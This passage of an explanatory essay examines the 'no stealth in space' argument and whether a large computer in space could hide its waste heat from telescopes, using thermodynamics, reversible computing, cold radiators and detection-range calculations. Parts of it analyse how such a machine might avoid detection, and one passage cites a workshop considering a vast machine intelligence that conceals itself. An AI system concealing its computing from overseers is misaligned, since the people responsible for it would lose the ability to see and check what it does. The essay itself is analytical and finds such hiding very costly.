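# The "no stealth in space" argument and whether large computers could hide their heat

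## What the argument says and where it comes from

"No stealth in space" is a slogan for the argument that a spacecraft cannot hide. Any machine that runs on power gives off heat. On Earth, the air carries that heat away, and the surroundings are often about as warm as the machine. In space, a warm object glows in infrared light, which has wavelengths too long for the eye to see, against a sky only about three degrees above absolute zero. Proponents conclude that a good enough telescope will find it.

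Science-fiction readers and wargame designers developed the "no stealth in space" argument for warships, and most of the literature consists of forum threads, hobby websites and one well-known essay. The argument applies just as directly to computers, because a computer turns nearly all the power it draws into waste heat, which it must get rid of. An orbital data centre (a satellite or group of satellites built mainly to run computers) would have no air or river to absorb that heat.

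Written out as premises, with temperatures in kelvin (K, degrees above absolute zero), the argument is:

1. Every working machine produces waste heat.
2. In a vacuum, heat can leave a machine only as radiation or along with matter that the machine throws away.
3. The sky behind the machine is very cold, about 3 K.
4. Infrared telescopes are sensitive enough to pick out a warm object against that sky from a great distance.
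5. Therefore anyone with such telescopes will see every working spacecraft.

The first two premises are ordinary thermodynamics, and hardly anyone in the debate disputes them. The third is right for the emptiest parts of the sky, but the sky background (the light a telescope receives from everything except its target) also includes sunlit dust and distant galaxies. The fourth depends on the telescope and on how large, warm and distant the object is. Even if all four hold, the conclusion also requires that somebody point the telescope at the right patch of sky for long enough and then recognise the speck as a spacecraft. Most of the dispute since the 1990s has been about that unstated premise.

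### How warm things shine

Two laws describe heat radiation. Both start from the blackbody, an ideal surface that absorbs all light falling on it and emits the most heat radiation possible at its temperature. A real surface emits some fraction of that, its emissivity, which lies between 0 and 1. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the power:

power = emissivity × σ × area × T⁴

Here T is the temperature in kelvin and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per K⁴. At 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, T⁴ is 8.1 billion, so one square metre of black surface radiates about 460 watts. Wien's law gives the peak wavelength of this emission as 2,898/T micrometres. At 300 K that is 9.7 micrometres, about seventeen times the wavelength of green light.

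The same calculation for a 3 K sky gives about 5 millionths of a watt per square metre, with a peak wavelength near one millimetre. The room-temperature surface therefore emits about a hundred million times as much power as an equal area of empty sky, at wavelengths where the sky emits almost nothing. This contrast is the main reason the argument is intuitively convincing.

Because emission depends on the fourth power of temperature, halving a surface's temperature cuts its emission to a sixteenth. At 21 K, the example temperature in ToughSF's *Permanent and Perfect Stealth in Space* (2018), a square metre emits only 11 milliwatts. A machine with a skin that cold would need roughly 40,000 times the area of a 300 K machine to shed the same heat. Designers of ordinary spacecraft instead use smaller, hotter radiators (surfaces that shed a spacecraft's heat as infrared light). In *Re: Space based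 combat*, Frank Crary (1993) compared 1,000 square metres of surface at 250 K with a 10-square-metre radiator at 800 K. If both are treated as black, they shed nearly the same power, about 220 and 230 kilowatts. The small radiator saves area and weight, but it is a hundred times brighter per square metre and its emission peaks at 3.6 micrometres instead of 11.6.

### Usenet and the Pluto claim

Scholars had applied this physics to satellites before hobbyists took it up. *Infrared Monitoring of Nuclear Power in Space*, from 1989, considered, among other things, what a US Air Force observatory on Maui could learn about reactors in orbit from their heat. Crary's post, an early example of the popular version of the argument, appeared in January 1993 on Usenet, the network of text discussion groups that preceded web forums. Crary was answering someone who had asked how close two destroyer-sized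 ships in deep space would have to come to detect each other.

Crary thought radar would reach perhaps 200 km, or 1,000 km before it used an unreasonable amount of power, and that heat was the better clue. A ship of that size would use between tens of kilowatts and a few megawatts, all of which it must eventually emit as infrared, and an astronomer with a good infrared telescope could detect it from millions of kilometres away. Crary added that searching the whole sky would take a few weeks, that a planet behind the ship would mask its heat, and that an uncrewed craft using little power "would be very hard to detect passively". Later and more famous versions of the argument tend to omit these qualifications.

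In January 1998 John Schilling, then in the aerospace engineering department of the University of Southern California, posted the figures that made the argument famous. They reached a wider audience that September, when Brett Evill (1998) opened a long thread, *He who radiates is lost*, by asking whether stealth would be worth attempting in space or whether infrared would always reveal a ship. A participant called Ian answered with Schilling's calculation, which assumed one space telescope with a two-metre aperture, working in visible and near-infrared light and able to sweep the entire sky within a few hours. Ian reported that this telescope would detect a Space Shuttle manoeuvring thruster from at least 15 million km, a small ship with a gentle ion engine from about 100 million km, and the Shuttle's main engines from 20 billion km, more than three times Pluto's average distance from the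 Sun.

Schilling later corrected the last figure in the same thread. The original post was off by a factor of 4π, and correcting it reduced the range for detecting the Shuttle to about six billion km, although a more expensive detector could restore the original range. Six billion km is very nearly Pluto's average distance from the Sun, so the corrected figure places the observer at Pluto rather than far beyond it.

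Later writers repeated the claim without the correction. In April 2000 the subject came up in *Detection by IR*, a thread that Thomas Barclay (2000) had started on a mailing list for players of a spaceship combat game. Another member, Brian Quirt, cited the Usenet calculation from memory, saying that telescopes of the day could see the Shuttle's thrusters firing in the asteroid belt and its main engines "significantly beyond Pluto". Quirt admitted to lacking the training to check this, and relied on an apparent consensus that the person who did the calculation was competent. *Essay on Realistic Space Combat* (Memphet'ran, 2011), a forum post that other sites copied, presented both statements as plain facts about off-the-shelf technology. By then, Ian's figure of 100 million km for the ion engine had become 150 million.

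The asteroid-belt half of the claim does not follow from the figures Ian relayed. Even at its nearest, the belt is more than 150 million km from Earth, at least ten times the stated range for a thruster. Ian had made the same mistake two days before giving the 15 million km figure, writing that a thruster would be visible beyond the belt. Whether or not these ranges are accurate, they apply to rocket engines that are firing, not to a warm hull.

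### Atomic Rockets and "The Hot Equations"

Winchell Chung, who signed as "Nyrath" on the 2000 mailing list, created the website Atomic Rockets, which became the standard place to look up the argument. In *Winchell Chung's Atomic Rockets*, the reviewer Nicoll (2021) recounts that Chung began the site in the 1990s to gather accurate information about spaceflight for science-fiction writers. Nicoll calls stealth in space the canonical example of a plot device that physics forbids. In *Five Strategies for Sneaking Stealthy Space Hijinks Into SF*, also from 2021, Nicoll links to Chung's entry instead of explaining the reasons, assuming readers already know them. Both articles also repeat a joke known as Nicoll's law, that any online thread that opens by explaining why stealth in space is impossible will soon fill with schemes for achieving it.

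People have sometimes defended the slogan "there ain't no stealth in space" with weak evidence. MetaFilter's *Applying Nicoll's Law* (2013) cites the fact that radio telescopes had picked up the Voyager 1 probe's 22-watt transmitter from outside the solar system. A commenter pointed out that the signal is visible mainly because the probe aims it at Earth through a dish. Detecting a signal that was designed to be received is poor evidence about whether a machine could be found if its owners wanted to hide it.

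The most formal version of the argument is Ken Burnside's article "The Hot Equations", a finalist for the 2015 Hugo Award for Best Related Work. Burnside designs space-combat games and checks science for novelists. According to a commenter who knew the work, the argument's premises were already in *Attack Vector*, a tabletop game Burnside published in 2004. Burnside says in Ad Astra Games' *Riding the Red Horse* (2014) that the article began when the editor Vox Day asked for a science piece for a new military science-fiction anthology, which came out in December 2014.

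*About The Hot Equations* (2015), a post on Will's Commonplace Book, quotes several central passages of Burnside's *The Hot Equations* in order to dispute them. Burnside argues that an observer who knows the spectrum of a ship's exhaust and the ship's distance and motion can work out how much mass the engine is pushing, so a decoy would need the same mass and engine as the real ship. He says that drifting in with the engines off would not hide a ship, because its life support and power plant "will be a detectable signal" and the enemy will know where to look after seeing the burn. Will objects that an uncrewed ship can hibernate on very little power. A commenter, Matt Picio, replied that electronics need a certain temperature to work and that any heat they hold will eventually radiate away.

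That exchange comes closest to the problem of a hidden computer, and neither side quite settles it. Picio is right that the heat must come out, but how far away anyone could notice it depends on how many watts the electronics use.

### Looking in the right place, and noticing

The oldest objection is that space is too large to search easily. In *Re: SPACE: Lunar Warfare* (1997), Mark Grant responded to a claim that military satellites could already detect temperature changes of a fraction of a degree on the ground. He replied that what mattered was how much area they scanned at once. Erik Max Francis made the same point in Evill's thread the following year, saying that a telescope could detect a thruster if its operators already knew where to look, but that the solar system is big. Another participant, J. Clarke, added that astronomers had not yet found all the asteroids.

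Ian replied that a future warship would carry a sensor able to scan the solar system in minutes. Schilling gave a better reply, which was that astronomers devote a tiny share of their effort to nearby objects, and judging a military search by their results is like judging anti-submarine warfare by how often fishermen bump into submarines. This seems a fair answer about what a determined power could do, though it implies that the outcome depends on spending.

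A second difficulty is that a search for warm objects will find asteroids as well as ships. Paul Dietz pointed out that sunlight warms asteroids far above 3 K and that astronomers already measure them by their heat. He was correcting Ian, who believed they were as cold as the space around them and so would not show up in the infrared. Evill estimated that an inert body at Earth's distance from the Sun settles at about 260 to 270 K, not far below a room-temperature hull. Evill suggested telling ships from asteroids by their brightness at several wavelengths, which reveals their temperature. That would work well for a ship with a hot radiator and less well for one with a cool radiator.

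Mikkel Haaheim raised a different objection in the Usenet thread *James S.A. Corey's answer to There Aint No Stealth In Space* (2016). Haaheim accepted that sensors would register a ship's heat, but argued that stealth means being noticed too late for the other side to respond, and has never required invisibility. Radar picks up a stealth bomber, but the return is about as strong as a goose's, and operators or their software discard it. A solar system rich enough to have warships would also have thousands of freighters and reactors, so an attacker would only need to avoid looking unusual among them.

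Haaheim also criticized Burnside's proposed four-hour sky scan, arguing that the telescope would have only a one-in-twelve chance of imaging a ship during a 20-minute burn that dumped its stored heat. Haaheim added that the images would be coarse, with each pixel covering 35 km for a ship as far away as the Sun, but the correct figure is about 1,400 km. An image of 100 square degrees with 350 million pixels has about 18,700 pixels along each side, so each pixel covers about nine millionths of a radian, or 1,400 km at a distance of 150 million km. The error makes the scan's position estimates seem more precise than they would be. It also overstates how far a drifting ship would move across the image between scans. The ship would move about 100 pixels, rather than Haaheim's 4,000, so linking one sighting to the next would be easier than Haaheim supposed.

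### A strong claim and a weak one

People use the slogan "no stealth in space" for two claims. The strong claim is that no warm object can hide from anyone. Memphet'ran comes close to this, writing that each side in a space war will always know exactly where the other is, apart from the delay of light. The weak claim is that hiding is possible but costly, and will be partial and temporary.

The weak claim has wider support, including from people usually counted on the other side. Ian declared "You can't hide", but allowed in the same thread that a very cold ship could coast in from deep space for months with its heat directed away from the enemy. The blog Up-Ship (2020) starts with the contrast between a warm ship and the 3 K sky, but concludes that hiding even a craft with a running reactor should be possible within limits. In *Stealth space*, on the forum for the space-combat simulation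 Children of a Dead Earth, a player calls Atomic Rockets "very optimistic" about detection and says it takes time in practice, perhaps months. ToughSF's *Stealth in Space is Possible IV* (2016) treats stealth as a scale from a low chance of detection to certain detection.

Experts on real satellites similarly told Breaking Defense's *Hide and seek* (2024) that hiding something in orbit forever is close to impossible, but that operators can make a satellite harder to keep in view around the clock. In Breaking Defense's *China, Russia experiment with stealthy satellites, Space Force official says* (2025), US Space Force official Ron Lerch described Chinese and Russian experiments aimed at making satellites harder for radar and telescopes to find, which is a different problem from suppressing their heat.

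Taken literally, the strong claim is false. Every telescope has a faintest source it can detect, and radiation thins out with the square of distance, so any given instrument will miss a weak enough source far enough away. Crary already granted this in 1993, in a remark about low-power uncrewed craft. The strong claim then reduces to a bet that anything doing useful work in space gives off far more heat than it could conceal. Schilling argued that space travel takes so much energy that a ship is visible if even a tiny fraction of a percent leaks out in all directions. Any scheme for hiding it would therefore have to be more than 99.999% efficient.

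### Why a computer is a different case

Warships and computers need different things from stealth, so they require different tests. Here, a computer counts as thermally hidden if, for as long as it runs, no plausible sensor receives enough of its heat to distinguish it from the background. Plausible sensors include those in places the computer's owner did not expect, but not telescopes of unlimited size.

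Several of the best arguments against stealthy warships apply less well to a computer. Observers may well see it travel to its orbit, but it need not fire a large engine after that, so the Pluto claim barely applies. It also has no crew to keep warm. Memphet'ran's main objection to storing heat on board was that an attacker must eventually reveal itself by turning onto a collision course. A computer does not have to approach anyone, and its owner can leave it far from every known telescope.

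However, a computer is harder to hide the longer it has to run. Haaheim's standard, that the enemy notices too late, suits an attack because detection no longer matters once it is over. A computer meant to run for years would have to avoid detection the whole time. It also can't hibernate, as Will's uncrewed ships do, without stopping its work. A warship can store its heat during its approach and release it in a burst when nobody is looking, but a computer drawing a steady megawatt produces 86 billion joules of heat every day. Its storage would have to absorb that much again each day until the machine was switched off.

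## Thermodynamics: why a computer must shed heat, and how cold it can look

A computer in space takes in energy, as sunlight or from fuel on board, and the law of conservation of energy accounts for all of it:

power in = heat radiated + power sent away in beams or exhaust + growth of the energy stored on board

A computer in steady operation does not accumulate energy, and its radio or laser link normally carries away a very small part of its power. It therefore radiates nearly all the power it takes in as heat. It can store heat to release later or beam it in a chosen direction, but neither reduces the total amount it must radiate.

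A processor uses electricity to charge and discharge microscopic wires and switches, and all of that energy ends up warming the chip. *Technosignatures in the Thermal Infrared* (Wright, Zackrisson and Lisse, 2019) explains that an advanced technology would still give off waste heat, however efficient it became. Computers need several orders of magnitude less energy per calculation than they did in the 1960s, yet 100% of the power they draw still leaves as heat. Their total consumption has also risen by several orders of magnitude, because people used the efficiency gains to compute more. More efficient chips help hide a computer only if its owner keeps the amount of computing the same and lets the power fall.

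The power in this balance includes all the power the spacecraft absorbs. If solar panels turn a fifth of the light they absorb into electricity, a computer drawing 1 gigawatt (GW, a billion watts) needs panels that absorb 5 GW, and the spacecraft has to radiate all 5 GW.

### The least heat a calculation can release

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer found that erasing information must release a minimum amount of heat. A bit that could be 0 or 1 before erasure is always 0 afterwards. This reduction from two possible states to one lowers the memory's entropy (its disorder) by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much. At temperature T, this requires at least kT ln 2 of heat per bit, known as the Landauer limit, which is 2.9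 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K. The review *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) explains that the limit applies to any physical computer, including a quantum one.

Ordinary arithmetic routinely erases information. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) gives the example of adding 2 and 2. The answer, 4, could also have come from 1 and 3, so a machine that keeps only the answer has lost information about which numbers it added.

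Today's chips use far more energy than the Landauer limit. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that switching one logic gate in CMOS, the standard chip technology, takes between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹³ joules, or 35,000 to 35 million times the limit at room temperature. Fetching one bit from main memory takes about 5 × 10⁻¹² joules, nearly two billion times the limit. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) also estimates that moving data takes more energy than computing, with a memory access using about a thousand times as much as a 32-bit arithmetic operation.

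For whole chips, *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) lists peak efficiencies of about 40 trillion 4-bit operations per joule for Nvidia's B200 and 25 trillion for its 2026 successor, the R200. The R200 is faster but draws about twice the power, and its efficiency gains come mostly from using less energy to move data around the rack. One operation on either chip therefore releases roughly ten million times the heat of one ideal bit erasure. Sharma cautions that the true gap is smaller, because a single arithmetic operation flips many bits.

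*Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives a much larger ratio, about 10¹⁹, between the energy a language model uses per token (a word or part of a word) and the Landauer limit for erasing the 12 bits the token is taken to hold. This limit counts only the output, though an ordinary chip also erases an enormous number of intermediate results to produce each token. The ratio therefore compares the model with a machine that erases nothing except its output.

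Ho and colleagues estimate that engineers could improve conventional chips to at most about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, with a wide margin of error. A switch needs perhaps ten to a hundred times the Landauer energy to hold its state reliably, each operation needs at least 30 switches and perhaps 3,000, and charging the wires between them also takes energy. A chip at this limit would be about 200 times as efficient as the chips of 2023 and about 120 times as efficient as the B200 at its peak.

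A computer that now draws 1 GW could then do the same work on about 8 megawatts (MW). By the inverse-square law, a given telescope would have to be about eleven times closer to detect it. Landauer's limit itself is far lower. At Sharma's working figure of 10¹² operations per joule, a 1 GW computer performs 10²¹ operations a second. If each took 30 to 3,000 switches, and each switch released only the Landauer minimum, the total would be between 90 watts and 9 kilowatts. (These power and range figures are calculated here from the cited efficiencies.)

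### What reversible computing can save

The limit applies to erasure, so Landauer considered a computer that never erases. It would have to keep a record of every step, and he concluded that the records would soon fill the memory. In 1973 his colleague Charles Bennett found a solution. The computer runs a calculation forward, copies the answer, and then runs it backward, which returns the working memory to blank without erasing anything. This takes about twice as long. In 1989 Bennett showed that a little extra memory shortens the delay.

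Reversible logic saves energy in practice only if the circuit also recovers its charge. An ordinary chip switches a wire by connecting it abruptly to the power supply, and the rush of charge heats the metal. An adiabatic circuit raises and lowers the voltage gradually, so most of the charge flows back to the supply. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a design tool for such circuits, explains that this recovery in turn requires reversible logic, because charge can return only along a conducting path, and that path exists only if the circuit un-computes its state. A circuit that discards a bit therefore loses the full energy of a switching event, which is at least thousands of times the Landauer minimum.

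Reversible computers must run slowly to save energy. In adiabatic circuits, the energy used per operation is roughly proportional to speed, so a chip running ten times slower uses about a tenth of the energy per operation. Ten such chips match the original's output and together emit about a tenth of its heat. An owner with plenty of hardware and no deadline could slow the chips further, which makes reversible computing attractive for concealment. Leakage eventually limits the savings, because transistors leak a little current even when idle, and a slower chip loses more energy to leakage per operation.

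Some heat would remain even with perfect components:

- Errors. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, notes that a reversible computer still makes mistakes at some rate, and that correcting each one generates at least k ln 2 of entropy per bit.
- New data. A computer that keeps receiving inputs and storing answers eventually runs out of blank memory. It must then overwrite something, at the Landauer cost.
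- Communication. Earley (2020), in *Engines of Parsimony*, found that reversible computers pay a hidden entropy cost when they synchronise with each other. Ordinary machines waste so much energy that nobody notices it, but in a large reversible machine with little power to spare, communication slows almost to a stop.

These costs could be tiny compared with today's consumption. They still rule out a useful computer that emits no heat at all.

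### Reversible chips in 2025 and 2026

The most advanced example in conventional silicon comes from Vaire Computing, a London company co-founded by Hannah Earley, who wrote *Engines of Parsimony*. In May 2025, Kahn (2025) reported the company's claim that its components could halve the electricity needed for many computations. That August, Vaire tested a complete chip, Ice River, which used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Michael Frank, a Vaire scientist who worked on reversible chips at MIT in the 1990s, says Ice River is the first to combine reversible logic and an energy-recycling power supply on the same chip.

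Ice River is a long way from a processor that could run an AI model. Earley told eeNews Europe that the team had put most of its effort into the power supply and kept the logic simple, with adders and shift registers (chains of memory cells that pass bits along). A second chip was to concentrate on logic, but the news list on Vaire's website, which runs to September 2026, includes no result from it. The company says it believes all computation will be reversible within 15 years. For now, a 30% saving would shorten a telescope's range for detecting a computer by about 16%.

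Superconducting circuits have come much closer to the limit. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) cites a 2019 experiment in which Yoshikawa and colleagues built an eight-bit adder that dissipated 24 kT per junction, about 35 times the Landauer limit at the circuit's own temperature. Such circuits work only when very cold. On Earth, refrigerating them takes far more power than running them, but in deep space they may stay cold enough without a refrigerator.

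### A very large, very cold radiator

Suppose the owner has cut the power as far as possible and still has 1 GW of heat to shed. The simplest way to make it less conspicuous is to spread it over so large a surface that the surface stays cold. The area follows from the Stefan-Boltzmann law, after subtracting what the surface absorbs from the 2.7 K microwave background:

area = power / [emissivity × σ × (T⁴ − 2.7⁴)]

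At 300 K, a surface radiates about 460 watts per square metre, so shedding 1 GW takes 2.2 square km. Radiated power is proportional to T⁴, so at 30 K the same heat needs ten thousand times the area, or about 22,000 square km. At 4 K, heat absorbed from the cosmic microwave background starts to matter. It cancels about a fifth of what the surface emits, leaving a net 11.5 millionths of a watt per square metre.

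The table gives results for several temperatures, calculated here for a perfectly black surface. The last two columns assume a flat square panel that radiates from both faces and weighs 5 grams per square metre. Solar-sail films are already this light, according to *Slysh haloes* (Garrett 2026).

| Surface temperature | Radiating surface for 1 GW | Peak wavelength | Side of square panel | Mass of film |
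|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K | 2.2 sq km | 0.0097 mm | 1 km | 5 tonnes |
| 100 K | 180 sq km | 0.029 mm | 9 km | 440 tonnes |
| 30 K | 22,000 sq km | 0.097 mm | 100 km | 54,000 tonnes |
| 12 K | 850,000 sq km | 0.24 mm | 650 km | 2 million tonnes |
| 4 K | about 90 million sq km | 0.72 mm | 6,600 km | 220 million tonnes |

The 30 K radiator is slightly larger in area than Wales, and the 4 K radiator has more than half the area of all the land on Earth. Each radiator also has more mass than its film alone, because heat has to reach every part of the panel, either through coolant pipes or from chips spread across it.

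A computer can shed its heat without a refrigerator. Heat flows by itself from warm chips to a colder skin, which settles at the temperature where it radiates as much power as it receives. A refrigerator is necessary only if the chips are to be colder than the radiator, and cooling them this way doesn't reduce the total heat, even with an ideal refrigerator. Erasing a bit in a chip at temperature T releases kT ln 2 of heat, but pumping that heat to a warmer radiator takes work, which also becomes heat. With an ideal refrigerator, the total is k ln 2 times the radiator's temperature, the same as for erasing the bit in a chip at that temperature, and with a real refrigerator it is higher.

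### Sunlight and starlight limit how cold it can get

A radiator also has to shed any sunlight it absorbs. Garrett gives the temperature of an unpowered grey sphere, one that absorbs and emits equally well at all wavelengths, as 278 K at Earth's distance from the Sun. The temperature falls in inverse proportion to the square root of distance, reaching 28 K at 100 astronomical units (AU, the Earth-Sun distance) and 12 K at 550 AU. For comparison, Neptune is at 30 AU.

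A 30 K radiator is extremely hard to keep cold near Earth. If the 100 km panel in the table faced the Sun, about 15 trillion watts of sunlight would fall on it, 15,000 times the computer's own heat. Absorbing even one part in 15,000 of that sunlight would double the power the panel had to radiate, and it would reflect the rest as visible light. The owner could turn the panel edge-on to the Sun or put it behind a sunshade, but the shade would itself be large, sunlit and fairly warm.

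Farther from the Sun, a computer can run on sunlight and still be cold. Garrett shows that a thin sheet can collect light on one side and radiate from both, with the same area serving both purposes at any distance. As sunlight weakens and the temperature falls, the required collector and radiator areas grow by the same factor. By this rule, a sunlit sheet about 120 AU from the Sun settles at 30 K. A sheet that absorbs and re-emits 1 GW there has the dimensions in the table, although its chips would receive only the part it converts to electricity.

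Garrett estimates that even between the stars, light from the rest of the Galaxy keeps a grey surface at about 3.5 to 4 K, warmer than the 2.7 K of the cosmic microwave background. The 4 K radiator in the table is therefore optimistic. With surroundings at 3.5 K it would need about 170 million square km, and at 4 K it could shed no heat at all. It could do better only by reflecting starlight while still emitting at longer wavelengths.

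### Using the same energy more than once

A cold radiator could in principle also reduce the amount of heat a spacecraft emits, because an engine can turn part of the heat flowing from the warm chips to the radiator back into electricity. The fraction recovered is at most 1 − (cold temperature / warm temperature), which is 90% for chips at 300 K and a radiator at 30 K. At that limit, chips running on 1 GW would need only 100 MW of new power, with the other 900 MW recycled. The spacecraft would radiate 100 MW, using a tenth of the radiator area it would need without recovery. A formula Wright uses for more practical engines, 1 − √(cold / warm), gives 68% recovery and about 320 MW of emitted heat. The engines would add mass and complexity.

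Wright applies the same idea to Dyson spheres, hypothetical swarms of satellites that capture most of a star's light. Writers have imagined nesting them into a "Matrioshka brain", in which each outer layer runs on the waste heat of the layer inside it. Five layers, with temperatures stepping down from 1,000 K to 10 K, could do internal work equal to 3.6 times the starlight energy entering the system. But Wright finds no benefit from nesting if the computers run at the Landauer limit, because one cold outer layer could do as many calculations. Nesting might help computers that use much more energy than the limit requires, as present ones do.

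Sheehan (2012), in *Infrared Cloaking, Stealth, and the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, proposes a device that turns heat into electricity without a colder side. A computer with such a device could run forever on its own waste heat and emit no extra heat, but the second law forbids such a device. Sheehan's candidate is a silicon diode with a tiny vacuum gap, which would supposedly do net work as the gap opened and closed. Sheehan counts more than 60 publications that challenge the law's universality, but acknowledges that the scientific community has recognised no experimental violation.

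Apart from that proposal, Sheehan's paper usefully sets out the standard view. Low-emissivity paint can suppress emission in a chosen band, and metamaterials (surfaces with fine artificial structure) can steer some wavelengths around an object. But a cloak that trapped all the infrared from a working machine would make the machine overheat. Sheehan therefore concludes that hiding such a machine across the whole infrared would require an exception to the second law, and there is no good evidence that one exists.

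### Cold computers around other stars

Astronomers have studied large computers most closely as things that other civilisations might have built, and they disagree about how cold those would be. Wright starts from the same energy balance as above. For a complete shell around a star, the power radiated must equal the star's luminosity L, so the shell's temperature T depends only on its size. The greatest possible number of bit erasures per second is then

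rate = (4/3) × L / (kT ln 2) × (1 − T/T*)

where T* is the temperature of the star. The last factor is the largest share of the starlight that an engine could turn into work, and the 4/3 arises because radiation carries away more entropy than the same energy conducted as heat. A colder shell can compute more, but it has to be larger, and the rate grows only as the fourth root of its mass. Doubling the computation takes sixteen times the material. A builder with little material does best to put it as close to the star as the equipment can stand. Wright therefore expects waste heat to be warm, in the mid-infrared or at even shorter wavelengths.

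In August 2026, Garrett argued the opposite. A long-lived civilisation might care more about computation per joule than per tonne, and each joule allows thirty times as many erasures at 10 K as at 300 K. Niobium superconducts without refrigeration beyond about 900 AU from a Sun-like star. Such a civilisation might fill the outskirts of its planetary system with thin sheets at 5 to 28 K. Garrett calls this a Slysh halo, after V. I. Slysh, who in 1985 proposed searching for cold structures.

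Neither argument assumes that the builders want to hide. An owner who wanted to hide would have a reason to accept Wright's mass penalty, a reason Wright's builders lack. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (Curtis, Adams and colleagues, 2026) briefly considers a vast machine intelligence that conceals itself, and notes that it would still have to send its waste heat somewhere.

Garrett's main conclusion is that such an owner cannot make a radiator fainter overall by cooling it at fixed power. The heat is instead emitted from a larger surface and in the submillimetre band, at wavelengths just under a millimetre. A 30 K surface emits very little in the mid-infrared, where most searches for waste heat have looked, so cooling does help hide it from those searches. At 0.87 mm, however, a 10 K halo is fourteen times brighter than a 30 K halo of the same power.

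Garrett hopes to find enormous halos. Archival surveys of nearby stars could reveal ones emitting about 10²⁰ watts, some five million times humanity's total power use, but a single trillion-watt unit 65 light years away would be undetectable. Distance alone hides a 1 GW computer from observers around other stars. Within one planetary system, the same formula, scaled down here to 1 GW, gives a brightness of about 1.9 millijanskys (a unit used in radio astronomy) for a computer at 12 K and 10 AU away, a little beyond Saturn's distance from the Sun. That is close to the depth of surveys with SCUBA-2, an existing submillimetre camera, which Garrett puts at about 2 millijanskys. At 30 K, the same computer would be about a tenth as bright to that camera.

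Garrett's calculation assumes a surface that emits equally well at all these wavelengths, but he acknowledges that a builder could design one that emits little at the wavelengths astronomers use. The surface would then have to be larger or warmer to shed the same heat at other wavelengths, and the owner would need to know which wavelengths nobody was observing.

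## How far away a warm object can be detected

A telescope can detect a computer's heat if enough of it arrives, at wavelengths the telescope can record, to stand out from the light of the sky behind it. Each of these conditions has a formula, and together the formulas give the maximum detection distance for any power, temperature and telescope.

### The detection calculation

Heat that leaves a computer equally in all directions spreads over an ever larger sphere. At distance R the sphere has an area of 4πR², so

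power per square metre at the telescope = P / (4πR²)

A computer that radiates 1 MW delivers 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ watts per square metre to a detector 1 AU away. The 1 MW includes heat from any sunlight the spacecraft absorbs.

No detector records every wavelength, so astronomers measure brightness per unit of frequency. Their unit is the jansky, 10⁻²⁶ watts per square metre for each hertz. Planck's law, which gives a blackbody's emission at each wavelength, puts about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ of a 300 K surface's power into each hertz at 10 micrometres. Multiplying the two numbers gives about 8 microjansky (millionths of a jansky) for the 1 MW computer. A 1 GW computer at the same distance gives about 8 millijansky. (Both figures are calculated here.)

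The last step is to compare the object with the sky. Photons arrive at random, so a telescope that collects N background photons on average will find a total that varies by about √N from one exposure to the next. An object is detectable when its own photons clearly exceed that variation. A common threshold is five times, or "5 sigma":

signal / √(signal + background) ≥ 5

signal = s × A × t

background = b × Ω × A × t

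Here s is the number of photons per second from the object on each square metre, b is the same for each unit of sky, A is the mirror's area, t is the exposure time and Ω is the small patch of sky over which the telescope blurs a point of light. When the sky is much brighter than the object, the ratio simplifies to

signal-to-noise = s × √(A × t / (b × Ω))

Because s falls with the square of distance, the range grows as the square root of the computer's power but only as the fourth root of exposure time. Doubling the range takes sixteen times the exposure, and a sky sixteen times brighter halves the range. The range grows in direct proportion to the mirror's diameter, because a wider mirror collects more light and blurs a point over a smaller patch.

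### The infrared sky is not at 3 K

At 10 micrometres, most of the light reaching a telescope in the inner solar system comes from sun-warmed dust between the planets. *The Mid-Infrared Instrument for the James Webb Space Telescope, IX* (Glasse, Rieke and colleagues, 2015) models the dust's heat as the glow of material at 270 K. That is close to the temperature of an ordinary radiator, so the dust and the computer shine at similar wavelengths and no filter separates them well.

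There is very little of this dust. *How Dark the Sky* (Rigby, Lightsey and colleagues, 2022) gives its brightness as 15 megajansky per steradian at 10 micrometres and 31 at 20 micrometres, in a fairly dark direction well away from the plane of the planets. (The steradian is a unit of solid angle, and the whole sky covers 12.6 of them.) A black surface at 270 K would match the dust's brightness at 10 micrometres if it covered one thirteen-millionth of the view.

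The dust sets the limit for the James Webb Space Telescope at wavelengths shorter than 12.5 micrometres. At longer wavelengths the telescope's own warmth matters more. Rigby and colleagues estimate that at 20 micrometres Webb's sunshield, mirrors and structure add about 155 megajansky per steradian, five times as much as the dust. A colder telescope would detect warm objects from farther away at these longer wavelengths.

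The dust's brightness also varies with direction. *The Near-Earth Object Surveyor Mission* (Mainzer, Masiero and colleagues, 2023) gives an expected brightness of 1,700 to 22,000 nanowatts per square metre per steradian between 6 and 10 micrometres, depending largely on how close to the Sun the telescope looks. This thirteenfold difference in brightness changes the detection range by less than a factor of two, because the range depends on the fourth root of the brightness.

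A bright background does not hide an object if the background is steady. Webb's mirror has an area of about 25 square metres, and Glasse and colleagues measure a point source at 10 micrometres inside a circle 0.42 arcseconds in radius, which contains about 70% of its light. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.) In 10,000 seconds, a 1 MW computer 1 AU away would send about 4 million photons into that circle through Webb's 10-micrometre filter, and the dust would send about 150 million. The random variation in 150 million is only about 12,000, so the computer's signal would be roughly 350 times larger than that variation, even though the dust behind it is 35 times brighter than the computer.

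That figure, calculated here, assumes a perfect instrument, but real optics lose light and detectors add noise. The published limit for this filter is 0.58 microjansky at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10, so 8 microjansky would give a ratio of about 140. Dicken, García Marín and colleagues (2024) reported in *JWST MIRI Flight Performance* that sensitivity after launch was about 10% better than forecast, with an uncertainty of 14%.

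### Surveys and pointed observations

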